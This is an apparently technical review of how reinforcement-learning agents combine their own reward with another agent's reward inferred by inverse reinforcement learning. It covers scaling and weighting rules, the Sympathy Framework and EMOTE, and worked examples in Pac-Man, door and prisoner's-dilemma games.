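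The terms also fail to cancel if w varies from one situation to another. Suppose a square has a potential of 10, its neighbour has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. Moving onto the square adds 10 to the inferred reward, and moving off subtracts 10. With w = 0.5 and k = 1, these contribute +5 and −5, which cancel. But if w is 0.2 on the way in and 0.8 on the way out, they contribute +8 and −2. The learner's own step penalties total 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so each round trip gains it 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 points, and its best policy is to step back and forth for ever.

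A varying weight is the main contribution of Senadeera and colleagues' paper. Their learner becomes more selfish when its action leads to a state that is much better for the other agent than for itself, and less selfish in the opposite case. In the smallest Pac-Man maze, the learner's average weight on its own reward was 0.27 when it harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed it. Varying the weight is a reasonable way to stop a considerate agent from sacrificing itself, but it loses the protection against shaping that a constant weight provides.

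### A constant on every move

An unwanted constant in the inferred reward can lead the learner to put off eating its last pellet, as in the earlier example, and k affects how large the constant has to be. If the constant is b, and the learner loses 1 point of its own per move, each extra move changes the composite reward by

(1 − w)kb − w

With w = 0.5 and k = 1, the learner gains by prolonging the game if b is greater than 1. With k = 10, b only has to exceed 0.1.

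A negative constant makes the learner try to end the game sooner. In the Pac-Man experiments, Pac-Man loses 1 point per move and 500 when the ghost kills it, which ends the game. Senadeera and colleagues' rescaled estimates for the ghost in the smallest maze include −257 for each move and +28 for killing Pac-Man. A learner playing Pac-Man that gave both agents' rewards a fixed weight of 0.5 would therefore lose 129 points per move and 236 for being killed. It would lose more by making two more moves than by being killed, so it should let the ghost catch it immediately.

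The ghost's behaviour may explain the −257. The ghost can end the game only by catching Pac-Man, so a large penalty on every move predicts its chase about as well as a large reward for the catch. Senadeera and colleagues' own learner, with its varying weight, still won often. But in a later game where the two agents could harm each other, the same method led to few wins and a lot of harm. Senadeera and colleagues suspect this was because the inferred weights for taking a step and pressing a button were about ten times too large relative to the rest. Changing k can't correct this kind of error because it scales every weight equally.

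### Rules that compare agents

Adding a constant to an agent's reward matters even in a game of fixed length if the learner compares the two agents' rewards instead of adding them. An inequity-averse agent, like those of Hughes and colleagues, needs both the zero point and the unit size of each agent's scale.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect, and each one's reward is minus their sentence in years. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence that prisoner receives.

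| | First prisoner | Second prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −6 |
| Only the first defects | 0 | −8 |
| Only the second defects | −3 | −5 |
| Both defect | −2 | −7 |

The extra five years from the conviction don't change the choice of a prisoner who adds up the two rewards. If the first prisoner cooperates, the total is −7 when the second cooperates and −8 when the second defects. Without the conviction, the totals would be −2 and −3, so cooperating is better by 1 in both cases.

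Now suppose that each prisoner cares about its own sentence but also loses half the difference between the two sentences, whoever is ahead. If the first prisoner cooperates, the second prisoner's options are worth:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Without the conviction | −1 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| With the conviction | −6 − 2.5 = −8.5 | −5 − 1 = −6 |

The second prisoner should cooperate without the conviction but defect with it, because defecting then narrows the gap by keeping the other prisoner in prison for longer. Changing the unit can have the same effect. If we leave out the conviction but double all the second prisoner's rewards, cooperating is worth −2.5 and defecting is worth −1.5.

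Demir and colleagues found in one experiment that agents that earned less per apple stopped moving under ordinary inequity aversion. Their revised method compares how well each agent is doing within its own range of rewards. That range sets a zero and a unit, which IRL alone does not provide.

Senadeera and colleagues' varying weight, w, also depends on both agents' values because it compares them. For each action, the learner subtracts the next state's value to the learner from that state's value to the other agent, then divides by the largest absolute difference among all the actions it could have taken. A logistic function converts the result to w, which is 0.5 when the two values are equal. The learner uses the rescaled inferred rewards in its composite reward, but it computes w from the classifier's original scores.

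For example, suppose the learner can open the door or walk past it, and the next state is worth 8 to the learner in either case. To the yellow agent, it is worth 8 if the door is open and 4 if it isn't. At the default sensitivity, the weights are:

| Values for the yellow agent | w if the learner opens the door | w if it walks past |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Doubled, to 16 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
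| Raised by 5, to 13 and 9 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Doubling the scores while halving β, or adding 5 to every score, would not change the predictions of the yellow agent's moves. But either change would make the learner more selfish, whichever action it takes.

### Predicting a partner without caring about it

An agent can predict its partner's behaviour accurately and still give no weight to what happens to the partner. Albarracin and colleagues separate prediction from this weighting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

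Their agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise its expected free energy. In this study, that essentially means maximising its expected payoff plus, for agents that learn about their partner, a bonus for moves that reveal more about the partner. Each agent minimises a weighted sum of its own expected free energy and its partner's, so the weight on its own corresponds to w.

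All the agents predict their partner's next move from the history of play. Some also learn about the partner by keeping a set of hypotheses about how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and empathic it is, and updating their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Albarracin and colleagues ran each pairing 25 times for 100 rounds, with agents that looked only one round ahead. When both players were of the same type, the results were:

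| Type of agent | w | Learns about its partner | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 1 | No | 0% | 100% |
| Predictive | 1 | Yes | 0% | 96% |
| Empathic | 0.4 | Yes | 95% | 0% |

Learning about the partner didn't produce cooperation, but giving weight to its payoffs did. The payoffs alone nearly guarantee this result. If the partner cooperates with probability p, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 + p points and gives its partner 4 − p more. The weighted gain is

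(1 − w)(4 − p) − w(1 + p) = 4 − p − 5w

With w = 1, this is negative for every p, so a selfish agent that looks only one round ahead should defect whatever it predicts. With w = 0.4, it is positive for every p, so the empathic agent should always cooperate. Predictions can change the better action only when w is between 0.6 and 0.8. The lower limit agrees with a formula that Powers and colleagues derive for prisoner's dilemmas in general. For these payoffs, the formula makes cooperating with a cooperator worthwhile once the altruism level λ exceeds (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3, which is equivalent to w falling below 0.6.

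Near that range, learning increased cooperation. When both agents had w = 0.6, they both cooperated in 53% of rounds if they learned about each other and in 28.5% if they didn't. At w = 0.7, the figures were 19.5% and 1.5%. Albarracin and colleagues call the effect of learning modest, which seems to understate it for these pairs.

Looking further ahead can also lead to cooperation. An agent with w = 0.7 played with a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the other player's last move. The agent cooperated in 47% of rounds when it planned one round ahead and in 95% when it planned two. Even a completely selfish agent that plans two rounds ahead should cooperate first with this partner, because cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. So the study can cleanly separate prediction from concern partly because its agents plan only a short way ahead.

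The empathic agent was also easy to exploit. Against a self-interested partner, it fell behind by 4.99 points per round, almost the maximum of 5. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating. Its weight was fixed, so it couldn't act on what it had learned about the partner.

Albarracin and colleagues argue that active inference provides a common currency for an agent's own preferences and its partner's welfare. But in these experiments the common scale comes from the payoff table, which gives both players' points in the same unit. If the empathic agent had to infer its partner's payoffs, it would also need a factor k to convert them to its own scale. With w = 0.4 and a partner that is certain to cooperate, the gain from cooperating would be 1.8k − 0.8, which is negative for any k below about 0.44. Suppose the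 agent inferred partner payoffs a quarter of their true size and a partner β four times too high. Its payoff-based predictions would be the same, but with k = 1 it would do better to defect.

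## Rescaling an inferred reward before combining it

Most rules for choosing k measure the size of both reward functions in the same way and then make the two sizes equal:

k = (size of the learner's reward) / (size of the inferred reward)

Doubling the inferred reward halves k, so it no longer matters how long the learner trained its classifier or which β it assumed. But such a rule also erases any real difference in how strongly the agents want things. The yellow agent's rescaled reward is the same size whether it badly wants its pellets or hardly cares. Each rule measures size differently, and so depends on a different assumption about what the two agents have in common.

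### Matching the event weights

The simplest measure is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or ℓ1 norm. In the door game, the learner's weights are 10 for eating one of its own pellets, 5 for winning, −1 for the door opening and −1 for each step, which sum to 17 in absolute value. Suppose it infers weights of 4, 0, −1 and −1 for the yellow agent, which sum to 6. Matching the sums gives k = 17/6 = 2.83, so the yellow agent's pellet is worth 11.3 of the learner's points. Matching the largest weights instead gives k = 10/4 = 2.5 and a pellet worth 10.

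The ℓ1 rule assumes that both agents have the same total concern to divide among the listed events. The largest-weight rule assumes that whatever each agent cares about most matters equally to both. Neither rule accounts for how often an event happens, so a step, which happens on every move, counts as much as a win, which happens at most once.

Suppose an estimation error turns the yellow agent's step weight from −1 into −7. The sum rises to 12, k falls to 1.42, and the pellet's rescaled weight falls from 11.3 to 5.7, although its estimated weight hasn't changed. The largest-weight rule does no better, because −7 is now the largest weight and k becomes 1.43. This error is easy to make because the yellow agent can't end the game, so it would behave almost identically whatever it lost per step.

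Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used the ℓ1 rule before Senadeera and colleagues adopted it. They wanted a Pac-Man player to score points while respecting an unstated norm, in this case not eating ghosts, which it had to infer from recorded games. They first tested their IRL method on 100 games by a player that simply maximised its score, so they knew the right answer. Rescaling their estimates by the ℓ1 rule gives:

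| Event | True weight | Inferred weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a pellet | 10 | 2.2 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 |
| Losing | −500 | −837 |

Noothigattu and colleagues report that the inferred weights lead to almost the same optimal policy as the true ones. But 2.2 is less than a quarter of what a pellet is actually worth. No other k would correct all four weights, because the ratios between them are wrong.

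The player that demonstrated the norm had a further penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, so its true weights sum to about 1,810. The learner's weights sum to 1,210, and the ℓ1 rule scales the demonstrator's reward down by a third to match that total. The final player switched between two policies, one for each reward, depending on a weighted sum of the two rewards. It ate many ghosts when the weight on the inferred reward was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. Halving k would have moved this threshold to about 0.36.

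### Matching the outcomes

Comparing whole games instead of single events can remove the problem with the step weight. Suppose each agent has three pellets and every game lasts the same number of moves. The learner can eat up to three pellets, and eating all three brings 35 points, including the bonus for winning. It can also keep the door shut, or open it and let the yellow agent eat up to three of its own, so there are 20 possible outcomes. If we leave out steps, the learner's total runs from −1 to 35 and the yellow agent's from −1 to 11.

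Matching the range between the best and worst outcomes gives k = 36/12 = 3. Matching the variance, a measure of how widely the outcomes spread around their average, gives k = 2.89 if all 20 outcomes are equally likely.

| What the rule makes equal | k | Yellow agent's pellet, in the learner's points | k with a step weight of −7 | Pellet with a step weight of −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.83 | 11.3 | 1.42 | 5.7 |
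| Largest weight | 2.5 | 10 | 1.43 | 5.7 |
| Range of outcomes | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Variance of outcomes | 2.89 | 11.6 | 2.89 | 11.6 |

The choice of rule hardly matters here when the weights are accurate, but it matters a lot when the step weight is wrong, and the last two rules are then clearly better. The error adds the same amount to every outcome, so it doesn't change the range or the variance. Potential shaping doesn't change them either, because it shifts every return from the same starting state equally.

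This protection disappears if games can differ in length. In the real door game, the learner can delay eating its last pellet for up to 500 of its own moves. If the shortest game takes each agent 20 moves, the learner's return runs from −501 to 15 and the yellow agent's from −501 to −9, so the range rule gives k = 516/492, or about 1.05. With a step weight of −7, k falls to 0.15. Most of each range now comes from the 480 wasted moves, which neither agent would want to make.

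### Giving each agent an equal say

Philosophers have compared these rules, mostly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Like the learner, that person needs a common scale, in this case to add up the values that two theories assign to an action. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which requires that theories in which the person has equal confidence have equal influence on the person's choices.

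They reject the range rule with an example. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have the same range, the lie is as bad under the theory that forbids lying as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

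The range rule favours anyone who sorts outcomes into two groups and sees little difference within each. Suppose one agent gives 0 to five outcomes and 1 to five others, while a second gives 0 to one outcome, 1 to another and 0.5 to the remaining eight. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 0.5 and 0.22. Switching from the range rule to the variance rule therefore makes the second agent's reward 2.2 times larger relative to the first's.

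Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a geometric argument for variance. An agent that values all outcomes equally has no influence on a sum, so one can measure an agent's influence by how far its values are from the nearest set of equal values. With ordinary straight-line distance, this measure is proportional to the standard deviation. Other measures of distance lead to the range or to the average distance from the median. They find straight-line distance the most natural but admit that it isn't obviously right.

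The other main argument for variance draws on voting theory. If a small increase in confidence in any theory should bring the same expected improvement by that theory's own standards, variance is the only measure that works.

Someone can give two agents equal say without claiming that they care equally. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that somebody might use such a rule for fairness, to stop a person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything, or as a compromise when there is no fact about how preferences compare. For the door game, these reasons are much easier to defend than the claim that both agents have the same amount at stake. But a learner that chooses k for fairness shouldn't describe the result as how much a pellet is worth to the yellow agent.

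### Which outcomes count

The variance also depends on how likely each outcome is. In the example with 20 outcomes, the door is open in 80% of them. If the learner opened it in only 10% of games, the yellow agent would usually get nothing, so its returns would vary less and k would rise from 2.89 to 6.27. Its pellet would then be worth 25 points to the learner. As the learner became more helpful, k would fall again.

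Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, face this problem when they apply the variance rule to agents that make a series of decisions. They train a separate action-value function for each moral theory. In every state, they compute the variance of each function's values across the available actions, then average this variance over the states the agent visits. Potential shaping doesn't affect the result, because it shifts all the values within a state equally. But the variance depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the scale set by the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the policy and the variance never converge, although they did converge in the main experiments.

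Matching the two agents' ranges afresh for every decision, though simpler, would remove the differences in stakes that make helping worthwhile. Suppose the learner loses 1 point by opening the door and the yellow agent gains 10. Matching their ranges over the two options, opening it or not, makes the loss and the gain equal. With equal weights, the learner would be indifferent, even if the yellow agent gained 1,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prove that matching decision by decision can lead to cycles, in which a person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

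Options that nobody would choose can also change the scale. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's grid worlds, a trolley is about to hit several people, and the agent can redirect it towards one person. A utilitarian theory counts everyone who comes to harm, while a rule-based theory counts only the harm that the agent causes. With five people on the track, redirecting the trolley is better by 4 on the utilitarian theory and worse by 1 on the rule-based one. Matching the theories' variances over these two options produces a tie between the options.

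Suppose the agent also has a "doomsday" option, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the other. Both theories reject it, but it increases the utilitarian variance so much that the utilitarian preference for redirecting the trolley shrinks to about an eighth of the opposing preference. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, adding this option often changed the agent's choice from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing. Similarly, a pit that would ruin the yellow agent's game could make its pellets count for less, even if the agent never went near the pit.

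### The Nash product

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) argues that since a reward function and a rescaled version of it lead to the same behaviour, methods for combining several agents' interests should give the same result for both. The Nash product, which John Nash proposed as a solution to bargaining problems, meets this requirement.

Write J for the learner's expected return from a policy and Ĵ for the yellow agent's, calculated from the inferred reward. The method also needs a *disagreement point*, the returns d and d̂ that the agents would get without an agreement. Among the policies that leave neither agent below its disagreement return, it selects the one with the highest value of

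(J − d) × (Ĵ − d̂)

Doubling the inferred reward doubles Ĵ and d̂, so the product doubles for every policy and the best policy stays the same. A constant added to both Ĵ and d̂ cancels out.

The method needs no common unit, but its result now depends on the disagreement point. For example, the learner might get 15 points if it ignores the yellow agent and 14 if it opens the door, while the yellow agent gets 0 if ignored and 10 if the door is opened, measured in its own units.

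If the disagreement point is what happens when the learner ignores the yellow agent, then d = 15 and d̂ = 0. Opening the door would leave the learner 1 point below d, so the learner keeps the door shut. The yellow agent has nothing to offer in return, so it gets nothing from bargaining.

If instead the disagreement point is a game in which nobody scores, then d and d̂ are both 0. The product is 15 × 0 = 0 with the door shut and 14 × 10 = 140 with it open, so the learner opens it. But the learner would also open the door if doing so lost it 14 of its 15 points, or if the yellow agent gained only a hundredth of a point. Neither disagreement point sensibly balances the learner's loss against the yellow agent's gain.

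The Nash product implies a scale factor. If the learner may randomise between policies, then with equal weights the policy it selects also maximises an ordinary sum in which k is the learner's gain divided by the other agent's gain. In the second case, k is 14/10, or 1.4. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls this a collective normalisation, because the scale depends on both agents. The rules that match weights, ranges or variances measure each agent separately.

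Ecoffet and Lehman's "Nash voting" instead gives each theory the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions. This also avoids a common unit, but when there is only one decision, each theory puts its whole budget on its favourite action. The theory with the higher credence then wins, however little it has at stake. In the door game, a learner with w = 0.51 would keep the door shut to save 1 point.

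### The Sympathy Framework

The Sympathy Framework, which Senadeera and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to infer another agent's reward, rescale it and act on it, all during the same training run. While it plays, the learner repeats six steps:

1. Fit a classifier to the other agent's recorded moves and infer its event weights, using cascaded supervised IRL.
2. Multiply the inferred weights by the k that the ℓ1 rule gives.
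3. Train a selfish action-value function on the learner's own rewards.
4. Train a model that predicts the next state for each action the learner could take.
5. Calculate w for the action it took.
6. Train a second action-value function on the composite reward w R + (1 − w) k R̂, and use it to choose actions.

In step 5, w is higher when the action leaves the other agent much better off than the learner. Let V(s′) be the highest selfish action value in the next state, and V̂(s′) the highest of the classifier's scores there. The learner calculates

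ρ = [V̂(s′) − V(s′)] / (the largest absolute difference between V̂ and V among the predicted next states)

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−cρ))

The designer chooses c, which controls how strongly w responds to ρ. The recommended value is 1. If the model predicts the next states correctly, ρ lies between −1 and 1, so w lies between 0.27 and 0.73 when c = 1.

Senadeera and colleagues tested the framework in three Pac-Man mazes and two versions of the door game. In the mazes, the learner plays Pac-Man and gets 10 points per pellet and 100 for winning. It loses 500 points if the ghost kills it and 1 for each step that earns nothing. The ghost chases Pac-Man 80% of the time and moves at random otherwise. Eating a power pellet lets Pac-Man harm the ghost for a while. Harming the ghost earns 50 points and sends it back to its starting position, so a selfish learner has good reason to do it.

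With c = 1, the sympathetic learner won often in all three mazes. It harmed the ghost less than a selfish learner did and also won more often. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that it won more often because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy than sometimes avoiding it and sometimes hunting it.

In the first version of the door game, the learner opened the door and still finished its own task. In the second, where only one of the yellow agent's pellets was behind the door, the learner won about as often but opened the door a little less. Raising c made the learner open the door more often and win less often. In two of the mazes tested with different values of c, all values above zero gave similar results.

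### What the weights on the learner's reward show

Senadeera and colleagues report the average w at several important moments:

| c | Harming the ghost, smallest maze | Being killed, smallest maze | Opening the door, first version | Opening the door, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

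With c = 1, the learner gave 73% of the weight to the ghost's reward when it harmed the ghost, which looks like consideration, and 86% to its own reward when the ghost killed it, which looks like self-protection.

But 0.86 is higher than the formula should allow, since w can't exceed 0.73 when c is 1 and the model predicts correctly. This is probably because the model failed to predict some of the worst states for Pac-Man, so the learner divided by too small a number.

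More seriously, the formula could give much the same pattern without any information about the ghost. If V̂ is zero everywhere, Pac-Man's own prospects are still usually good just after it has harmed the ghost, so V is positive, ρ is negative and w is low. When the ghost is about to kill Pac-Man, V is strongly negative and w is high.

The real scores may be close to this case. V̂ comes from the classifier's unscaled scores, so V and V̂ may not share a unit. Pac-Man's values can reach the hundreds, while a gap of about 2.8 between scores is enough to fit an agent that has four possible moves and the ghost's error rate. Senadeera and colleagues assume that the learner's rewards and the inferred rewards have comparable ranges. If the ranges aren't comparable, w mostly reflects how well Pac-Man itself is doing.

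Multiplying the scores by k would help, but their level would still be arbitrary. Another problem is that the formula measures which agent is better off, not whether an action causes harm. For example, if the next state is worth 8 to the learner whatever it does, and 4 or 3.9 to the other agent depending on the action, w is about 0.27 for both actions.

### Reading the inferred rewards

For the smallest maze, the average rescaled weights are as follows:

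| Event | Pac-Man's own weight | Ghost's inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man eats a pellet | 10 | −29 |
| Pac-Man wins | 100 | −14 |
| Pac-Man harms the ghost | 50 | −290 |
| The ghost kills Pac-Man | −500 | 28 |
| A step passes | −1 | −257 |

The signs of the inferred weights are plausible for a ghost that wants to catch Pac-Man quickly and avoid harm, but their sizes are much harder to believe. There are no true weights to check them against, because Senadeera and colleagues gave the ghost a fixed policy and no reward function.

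The −257 for a step comes partly from the ℓ1 rule. Pac-Man's weights sum to 661, and 500 of that is the penalty for dying, which can happen only once per game. The rule gives the ghost's weights the same total, but a large part of it goes to the step penalty, which applies on most moves. If Pac-Man lost 50 points by dying instead of 500, the same inferred weights would give the ghost −82 per step, so the ghost's apparent dislike of waiting depends on the size of Pac-Man's penalty for dying.

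The step weight applies only when nothing else happens, so the other weights should be read relative to it. Harming the ghost replaces the step weight of −257 with a weight of −290. The difference of 33 is only a little larger than the reported uncertainty of each weight (29 and 26), so it is weak evidence that the ghost minds being harmed more than it minds an ordinary move.

By the same reasoning, with w = 0.5, an empty step adds −129 to the composite reward and eating a pellet adds −9.5. The sympathetic Pac-Man gains about 120 points by eating a pellet instead of taking an empty step, while a selfish Pac-Man gains only 11. This stronger incentive not to waste moves might partly explain why the sympathetic learner won more often. If so, it did well partly because of an error in the inferred reward.

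The door game gives a more direct test, because both versions use an agent with the same aims:

| Event | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow agent eats a pellet | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| The learner eats a pellet | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| The door opens or is open | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| The yellow agent wins | −0.02 | 0.2 |
| A step passes | −1.9 | −4.2 |

The door weight changes partly because the two versions define the door event differently. But the yellow agent's own pellet is defined the same way in both, and its weight still almost triples. The large door weight in the first version takes up most of the total that the ℓ1 rule allows, which leaves less for the pellets.

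Senadeera and colleagues attribute the door-opening in the second version to the positive weight on the yellow agent's pellet. The averages don't support this very well. If w stays between 0.27 and 0.73, the pellet adds at most 2.3 to the composite reward, while the open door takes away at least 0.6 on every move, so the pellet's benefit would be gone in fewer than four moves. The weights may have been different earlier in training, or the step penalty may not apply while the door is open.

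Their explanation for the lower win rate at high values of c is more convincing. The yellow agent appears to dislike the learner eating its own pellets, with a weight of −3.3 in the second version. Eating one adds 10w − 3.3(1 − w) to the composite reward, which is negative when w is below about 0.25. With c = 1, w should never fall that low, but with c = 3 it can fall to 0.05, and the learner then loses reward by doing its own task. Senadeera and colleagues themselves conclude in their 2024 paper on *EMOTE* that the ℓ1 rule fails in more complex settings.

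## Inferring the reward through the learner's own value function

The rules for choosing k all rescale a finished estimate of the other agent's reward. Another option is to build the estimate from the learner's own values, so that it is in the learner's units from the start. Senadeera and colleagues do this with EMOTE, which replaces the classifier in the Sympathy Framework. They compare it to understanding somebody's pleasure in eating liquorice, which you dislike, by imagining that they are eating chocolate. EMOTE draws on two earlier methods, one for guessing another agent's goal and one for valuing its position.

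### Guessing a goal with one's own policy

An agent that has practised every goal in a game can guess another agent's goal by working out which goal would have led it to make the same move. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that do this during play. Each agent has a network that computes a probability for each action from the state, the agent's own goal and its current guess at the other agent's goal. To interpret a move, the agent runs the same network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess, usually ten times per move, to make the observed move more likely.

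In Raileanu and colleagues' coin game, two agents share a grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has one colour as its goal and can't see the other's. At the end, both receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins collected in one agent's colour, plus the square for the other agent's colour, minus the square for the third. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell which of the other two colours will raise the reward and which will lower it. Their agents learned to collect clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third. Agents that only predicted their partner's moves got about half of them right, but collected those two colours equally often.

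Across three games, the agent eventually guessed the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. None of these games required a common scale, because in two of them the agents shared a reward, and in the third, a race for scarce ingredients, the agent only had to predict its rival.

The method suits games with a short list of goals that the learner can pursue itself. To recognise that the yellow agent wants yellow pellets, the learner would need practice at collecting them, and someone would have to set the number of points it got for each. Raileanu and colleagues also assume that the other player is "just like the self" and leave exceptions to future work.

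### Valuing another agent's position

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, ignore what the other agent does and look only at where it is. After each move, their learner constructs the state in which the two agents have changed places, and reads its own highest action value there. It then trains a second action-value function towards

w [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − w) γ max Q(s′ₓ, a′)

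where s′ₓ is the next state with the agents' places exchanged. Both values come from the same function Q, so the method in effect sets k to 1.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, the one that was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 500 steps, and loses nothing by harming the cat. But being harmed would end the robot's run, so it gives a low value to the cat's position when the cat is in danger. With a lower w, the robot harmed the cat less often. It also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, partly because a harmed cat leaves the room and can no longer harm the robot.

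In the other test, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that already has four would get 0.6 for a fifth, while a human with none would get 1 for a first. The robot and the human shared the rewards most equally when w was 0.5. That is the right result for this game, because Bussmann and colleagues gave both the same schedule of rewards. If every battery had been worth twice as much to the human, the robot would have behaved the same way.

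In the door game this method would fail in a more basic way. The learner is rewarded for red pellets, so it would assign no value to the yellow agent's position beside a yellow pellet. It would assign a high value to the yellow agent's position beside a red pellet, and might even leave that pellet for the yellow agent, which has no use for it. Bussmann and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall but a cat is not. They suggest projecting only the kinds of reward that most agents share, such as physical harm, and letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it badly.

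*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also reports a later, unfavourable test of Bussmann and colleagues' method. The agent has to reach a goal without smashing vats on the way and should also rescue a trapped human. With their method, it did not reliably rescue the human or spare the vats. The broken vats are unsurprising, since changing places with the human gives the agent no reason to spare them.

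### How EMOTE works

EMOTE also reads the learner's own values, but first it changes the scene. It works as follows:

1. Take a state s, as the other agent saw it, and the action a that the agent chose there.
2. Pass s through a neural network, the Imagination Network, which rewrites it as a new state sₑ, the *empathetic state*.
3. Feed sₑ into a copy of the learner's own action-value function Q, and train the Imagination Network until the learner, placed in sₑ, would choose a.
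4. Take Q(sₑ, a) as the value that the other agent puts on a in the original state.
5. Invert the Bellman equation, as in the cascaded method, to turn these values into rewards.

Q learns only from the learner's own rewards, and Senadeera and colleagues refresh the copy every few episodes. The estimates are poor early in training because the learner hasn't yet found out what its own pellets are worth.

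Senadeera and colleagues illustrate this with red and green pellets in their 2023 preprint. Suppose the learner eats red pellets and the other agent eats green ones. The other agent has a green pellet just to its left and a red one just below, and it goes left. In the same spot, the learner would go down. If the Imagination Network swaps the colours, the red pellet is on the left, and the learner would go left too.

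Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to the learner, an empty step is worth −1, γ = 0.9, and there is no bonus for winning. In the rewritten state, going left is worth 10 to the learner. If nothing of value follows, the inverted Bellman equation gives 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10, so the learner infers that a green pellet is worth 10 to the other agent.

### The trade-off between the two losses

The Imagination Network needs a reason to swap the pellets and leave everything else alone. Its training therefore minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

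(1 − δ) × [−log π(a | sₑ)] + δ × ‖s − sₑ‖₁

The first loss measures behaviour, and is small when the learner would probably take the observed action. Here π is a softmax over the learner's action values with β = 1. The second, the reconstruction loss, adds up the absolute differences between the original state and the rewritten one. The designer chooses δ, between 0 and 1, to balance the two losses. They can't both reach zero if the agents want different things.

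The pellet example shows how much depends on δ. Suppose that each pellet the network changes adds 1 to the reconstruction loss:

| Rewritten state | Chance that the learner goes left | Pellets changed | Value of going left | Has the lowest loss when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours swapped | 94% | 2 | 10 | δ is below 0.39 |
| Green pellet turned red, so both are red | 50% | 1 | 17.2 | δ is between 0.39 and 0.76 |
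| No change | 2% | 0 | 6.2 | δ is above 0.76 |

With a high enough δ, the network copies the state unchanged, so the learner judges the other agent's situation by its own preferences, much as in Bussmann and colleagues' method. Senadeera and colleagues note that the inferred rewards then become the learner's own.

In practice, they found that high values of δ worked well because the network then reproduced walls and floors accurately. This is consistent with the example because the thresholds depend on how one measures the difference between states. If one averages the difference over the 25 cells that an agent can see, swapping the colours is best for any δ up to about 0.94. In one game, they first set δ to 1 so that the network learned to copy states before it began to alter them.

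### Three agents collecting pellets

Senadeera and colleagues tested two versions of the Imagination Network. E-Feature rewrites the state cell by cell, and E-Image transforms the whole view as a picture. They compared both with a hand-coded benchmark, in which fixed rules replace the network. The rules change the other agent's pellets to the learner's colour and, in games with a button, hide the button.

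In the first game, the learner shares a grid with two independent agents, each of which has pellets of its own colour. The learner earns points only for its own pellets, but it can step on the others', which removes them. It trains on

w R + (1 − w)(R̂₁ + R̂₂)

where R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the inferred rewards of the two agents. A considerate learner should finish its task while eating fewer of their pellets.

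| Learner | Share of games won | First agent's pellets eaten | Second agent's pellets eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| E-Feature | 0.93 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| E-Image | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| Cascaded IRL | 0.87 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Structured classification | 0.96 | 2.29 | 1.72 |
| Relative entropy IRL | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Hand-coded benchmark | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.08 |

E-Image matched the benchmark and ate about 30% fewer of the others' pellets than the selfish learner. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty of ±0.30 to ±0.38 on each pellet count. Even the intervals for E-Image and the selfish learner overlap, though this is only a rough guide because the paper doesn't define its ± figures.

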